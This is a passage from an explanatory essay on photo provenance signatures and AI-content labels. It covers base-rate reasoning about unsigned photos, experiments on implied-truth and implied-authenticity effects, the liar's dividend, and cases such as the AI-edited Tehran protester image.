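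People misjudge a photo from the second place when they apply the first place's expectations to it. They would put the odds at five to one that an unsigned photo is fake, when it has almost an even chance of being real. An editor who rejected every unsigned photo from the first place would lose 100 real ones and avoid 500 fakes, which she might accept. If she applied the same rule to photos from the second place, she would lose 475 of the 500 real ones.

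The significance of a missing signature depends on how many real photos arrive signed, not on how many phones can sign. If the woman with the bridge photo owned a Pixel 10 and sent the picture through WhatsApp in the usual way, it would arrive without a signature. Her brother should therefore conclude nothing from the missing signature, even if every phone in the country signed photos. Knowing her also gives him some reason to trust the picture. If someone expects 90% of the pictures from a particular source to be real, an unsigned one still has a 64% chance of being real where most real photos arrive signed.

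Marks on AI-made media have the opposite effect. If many fakes carry an AI label, a photo without one is more likely to be real. The table shows the chance that a photo with neither kind of mark is real, using the same invented mix of half real and half fake photos.

| Fakes that arrive with an AI label | 5% of real photos arrive signed | 80% of real photos arrive signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 17% |
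| 40% | 61% | 25% |
| 80% | 83% | 50% |

Viewers can therefore also trust an unmarked photo too much. Someone who believes platforms label 80% of fakes, when they label only 40%, would give an unmarked photo in the first column an 83% chance of being real instead of 61%. A forger who removes the label, or uses a generator that never adds one, benefits from that mistake.

### What experiments have found

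Researchers first measured this kind of effect with fact-checks. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people were slightly more likely to believe the headlines without one, which they called the implied truth effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings in their first experiment lowered belief in the flagged headlines by about 0.032 and raised belief in the others by about 0.011.

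Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, also tested whether labelling some AI pictures makes people more likely to believe unlabelled ones. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, six with real news photos and six with pictures that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the AI pictures, chosen at random, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really taken place. With either wording, the labels lowered ratings of the labelled AI pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of pictures without a label rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

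That gain is much smaller than the proportion of real pictures would justify. In the groups with labels, six of the nine unlabelled pictures (67%) were real, compared with half of all the pictures in the group without labels. A viewer who knew this and had no other evidence should have raised their rating by about 17 points out of 100, but participants raised it by about two. Participants weren't told what share of the AI pictures had labels, and they saw only three labels, so people who live with labels for years might react more strongly.

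Real photos gained slightly more than unlabelled AI pictures (0.024 against 0.011), but the study was too small to rule out chance. If the difference is real, labelling fakes could slightly help honest photographers.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI media made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also reduced people's belief in posts whose claims were true and their willingness to share them.

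A real photo with a false caption may gain the most from AI labels. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people about news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-made pictures. Labels reduced belief in false claims shown with AI pictures, but they also increased belief in false claims shown with human-made pictures and made people more hesitant about true claims shown with labelled AI pictures. Labelling would therefore make people more likely to believe the caption on the four-year-old photo of a flooded market in Lagos, which presents it as this morning's flood.

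All of these experiments labelled false or AI-made items, whereas the harm WITNESS fears would come from marking real ones. Nobody appears to have given some real photos a camera credential and then measured belief in the rest. The nearest evidence is a version of the headline study in which some headlines carried a "Verified" label and others carried warnings. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, this cancelled the extra trust in unlabelled headlines. The result fits the WITNESS argument, but losing undeserved extra trust is a milder effect than falling under suspicion.

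Nobody appears to have run such tests in India, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya or South Africa either. Höltervennhoff and colleagues studied Americans and Europeans. The German participants averaged 31 years old, and 60% had a degree. The results may not apply to a family WhatsApp group, where people probably look at who sent a picture before looking for a label. In South Africa and Kenya, people can find it impolite to correct a dubious message from a relative or fellow churchgoer, according to the book that includes Wasserman and Madrid-Morales's *Engaging and disengaging with political disinformation on WhatsApp* (2025). Someone who notices a missing mark may therefore say nothing.

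A direct test wouldn't cost much. Pawelczyk and colleagues spent about £2,100 on recruiting. Researchers in Lagos or Recife could show two groups the same mix of real and fake photos, with camera credentials on some of the real ones for one group only. They could then compare how much each group believes the real photos that carry no credential for either group.

### How people understand labels and credentials

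People misjudge pictures even without labels to mislead them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photo or a matching AI image. Many believed that the real photo was synthetic. People who thought the picture was AI-made rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, and their demand for its newsletter was lower by a similar amount, even when the photo was real. Part of that gap may exist because people who already distrust an outlet are quicker to assume that its pictures are fake. Labelling the AI images did little to correct mistaken beliefs.

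Younger people in some poorer countries describe a similar unease. RNW Media (2025) studied how people aged 18 to 35 in Benin, Nigeria, Uganda, Morocco, Nepal and Iraq respond to AI-made content, using a survey, focus groups and online conversations. It links such content to growing distrust of what people see online. The study didn't test labels, so it can't show whether they would help.

Researchers know more about the wording of AI labels. Earlier work that Pawelczyk and colleagues cite found that "AI-generated" sounds fairly neutral to people in the United States, Mexico and Brazil. People read "deepfake" and "manipulated" as signs that somebody meant to mislead, according to research that Höltervennhoff and colleagues review. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) compared ten label designs with 911 participants. Every design led people to believe that AI had made or edited the content,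 but their trust in the label depended on its design.

A valid Content Credentials record shows where a file came from, not whether its caption is true, which makes it harder to understand than a two-word label. Young and colleagues found general confusion about what provenance and watermarks are for, and report that platforms display them in very different ways. Golaszewski and colleagues say promotional material and some C2PA supporters have overstated what the technology can show. A user who has heard that credentials prove a picture is real may easily conclude that a picture without them is not real.

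Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many Indians, Nigerians or Brazilians would recognise the "cr" pin. The share is probably tiny, since few of the apps they use display it. Research on simple AI labels also leaves most of these people out. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held their focus groups in English with 18 people from the United States and the EU, and dropped one group because only two people came and their English wasn't good enough. Participants thought labels would help but were wary of how companies would apply them. People who read only Hausa or Bengali might react differently, and people who can't read need a spoken notice or a symbol that someone has explained to them.

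### The liar's dividend

A missing signature can increase the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in 2018.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* expresses the liar's dividend as one minus the probability that an unsigned recording is real. With the invented figures above, the dividend would be 83% where most real photos arrive signed and 51% where few do. Because a signed recording gives a liar no dividend, the same work describes the increase for unsigned recordings as a penalty for not signing. That is a fair description for a newspaper or a president's office that could have signed and chose not to. The woman who photographed the bridge on a cheap phone would face the same penalty even though she had no way to sign her photo.

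Experiments suggest that false denials can help politicians keep support after a scandal. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented replies from the politicians. When the reports were written, politicians who called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, but this largely failed against video. The experiments predate widely available realistic AI video, so false denials of video may work better now. Evidence from the three regions comes from individual cases. The Indian minister Palanivel Thiagarajan called two recordings fabricated, and experts found one of them authentic, but nobody measured whether the denial helped him.

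Claiming that a recording is fake can be useful even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander at the International Criminal Court who is shown on video giving an unlawful order and could claim that someone had cloned the voice. The judges may eventually reject the claim, but the prosecution may first have to find experts and spend time answering it. Lawyers for victims in a poor country could find that hard to afford.

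Outside court, speed matters more. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that a false claim only has to create "an interval of doubt", because a correction arrives after many people have made up their minds. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a real photo from Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and people shared the result as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-made. Young and colleagues describe this kind of attack, in which an AI edit discredits a genuine photo.

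Opponents of a government also sometimes dismiss real photos as fake. In February 2026 an American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and Iran's foreign minister posted a photo of rows of small graves. Some accounts belonging to the Iranian opposition abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks showed it was real. Alimardani and Rigot also quote a human rights defender from Tigray, in Ethiopia, who told the De|Center, a digital rights organisation, that her opponents had edited pictures and videos to discredit her. Communications blackouts during the war there were already making it hard to get evidence out.

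### The protester in Tehran

The best-documented case of a real picture losing credibility because of AI editing comes from Iran, which is outside South Asia, Africa and Latin America. But the picture went through the same steps as many shared in Lagos or Lima.

On 28 December 2025 a protester sat down in the middle of a main street in Tehran, facing security forces on motorbikes. Masud Piyahu filmed the scene. According to his lawyers, he posted the video on a private social media account, and other people shared it. On the Media's *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses* reports that the footage was poor because the camera had zoomed in from a tall building. Someone took a screenshot, and someone then tidied it up with an AI tool, which merged two of the officers into one. The Israeli government's Persian-language account shared the edited picture.

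The Iranian authorities dismissed the picture as fabricated. Alimardani and colleagues report that the Israeli post let the authorities present the protests themselves as a foreign plot.

The scene was real. Iran International's *Tehran's Tank Man* (2025) reported it the next day from a video sent to the channel, and fact-checkers confirmed it from several angles. RFE/RL's *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment* reports that in June 2026 Piyahu announced he was about to start a ten-year prison sentence and said he had never denied filming the scene. Jailing him for filming it makes it hard for the government to claim that it never happened.

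A capture signature on the original video would have been lost in the screenshot, if not earlier. A record from the editing tool would have been more useful, because it could have shown that AI had altered an existing picture and what it looked like before. Alimardani and colleagues argue that such a record would have made the scene much harder to dismiss. It would probably have saved journalists time, if it survived reposting. It might have changed fewer minds in Iran, because the authorities' story persisted even though the original video was already public. It's also doubtful that a capture signature would have been good for Piyahu. Alimardani and Rigot describe guards at checkpoints searching phones during the protests and detaining people who had footage on them.

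The authorities relied on visible traces of AI, not on the lack of a signature. The case is therefore good evidence of the liar's dividend, but it doesn't show that people distrust unsigned media. Viewers also had reasons to be careful with pictures from Iran. Fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW found what looked like AI errors, including mismatched shoes, in protest pictures that a photo agency had supplied to news outlets. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) describes people using AI to enhance photos of real prisoners until they looked manufactured, and presenting invented women alongside them.

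### Whether unsigned photos already count for less

For now, it makes sense for viewers to ignore a missing camera signature. In the invented example, a missing signature barely changes the odds that a photo is fake when 5% of real photos arrive signed, and the true share is almost certainly lower. The IPTC's July 2026 check of news images found none that a camera or phone maker had signed. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* also says that missing credentials leave a picture's origin unresolved. The German experiment suggests that people infer little from a missing label.

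This advice becomes harder to follow as signing spreads unevenly. A viewer in Berlin might one day be right to expect signatures on photos from Germany but not on photos from Kano, and most viewers won't know which phones people use in Kano. Young and colleagues suggest that if scepticism grows, checking tools could show a result meaning that they can't establish a file's provenance. They add that footage of abuses filmed by ordinary citizens may need other evidence. People could find such a message reassuring or read it as a warning, so someone should test it before millions of people see it.

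*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that provenance can raise confidence in verified content even if it can't label everything else. It recommends starting with official announcements, election information, major news and evidence. But as confidence in signed photos rises, confidence in unsigned ones falls. Where 80% of real photos arrive signed, 400 of the 1,000 doubtful photos are now certainly real, and the chance that each of the other 600 is real falls from 50% to 17%, because the total number of real photos hasn't changed. This drop is negligible only while few photos are signed.

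Platforms don't appear to demote or remove media just because it lacks a signature. India's detection duty can lead to labels on real footage, but the cause is a detector error rather than a missing credential. California's display duty for large platforms, which starts in January 2027, may do more to change what viewers expect, because unsigned photos would appear beside signed ones in the same feed with no explanation of the difference.

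No court appears to have rejected a photo because it had no Content Credentials. Brazil's election rules come closest. They let a judge shift the burden of proof to the person who posted the disputed content, but they don't mention signatures.

If newsrooms insisted on signatures, they would have almost nothing to publish. Any pressure to sign photos will probably reach freelancers first. A photo agency could give its staff signing cameras and then ask why a freelancer in Goma sends files without credentials. It could instead ask her for the original file and the name of another witness, which would cost her much less than a new phone.
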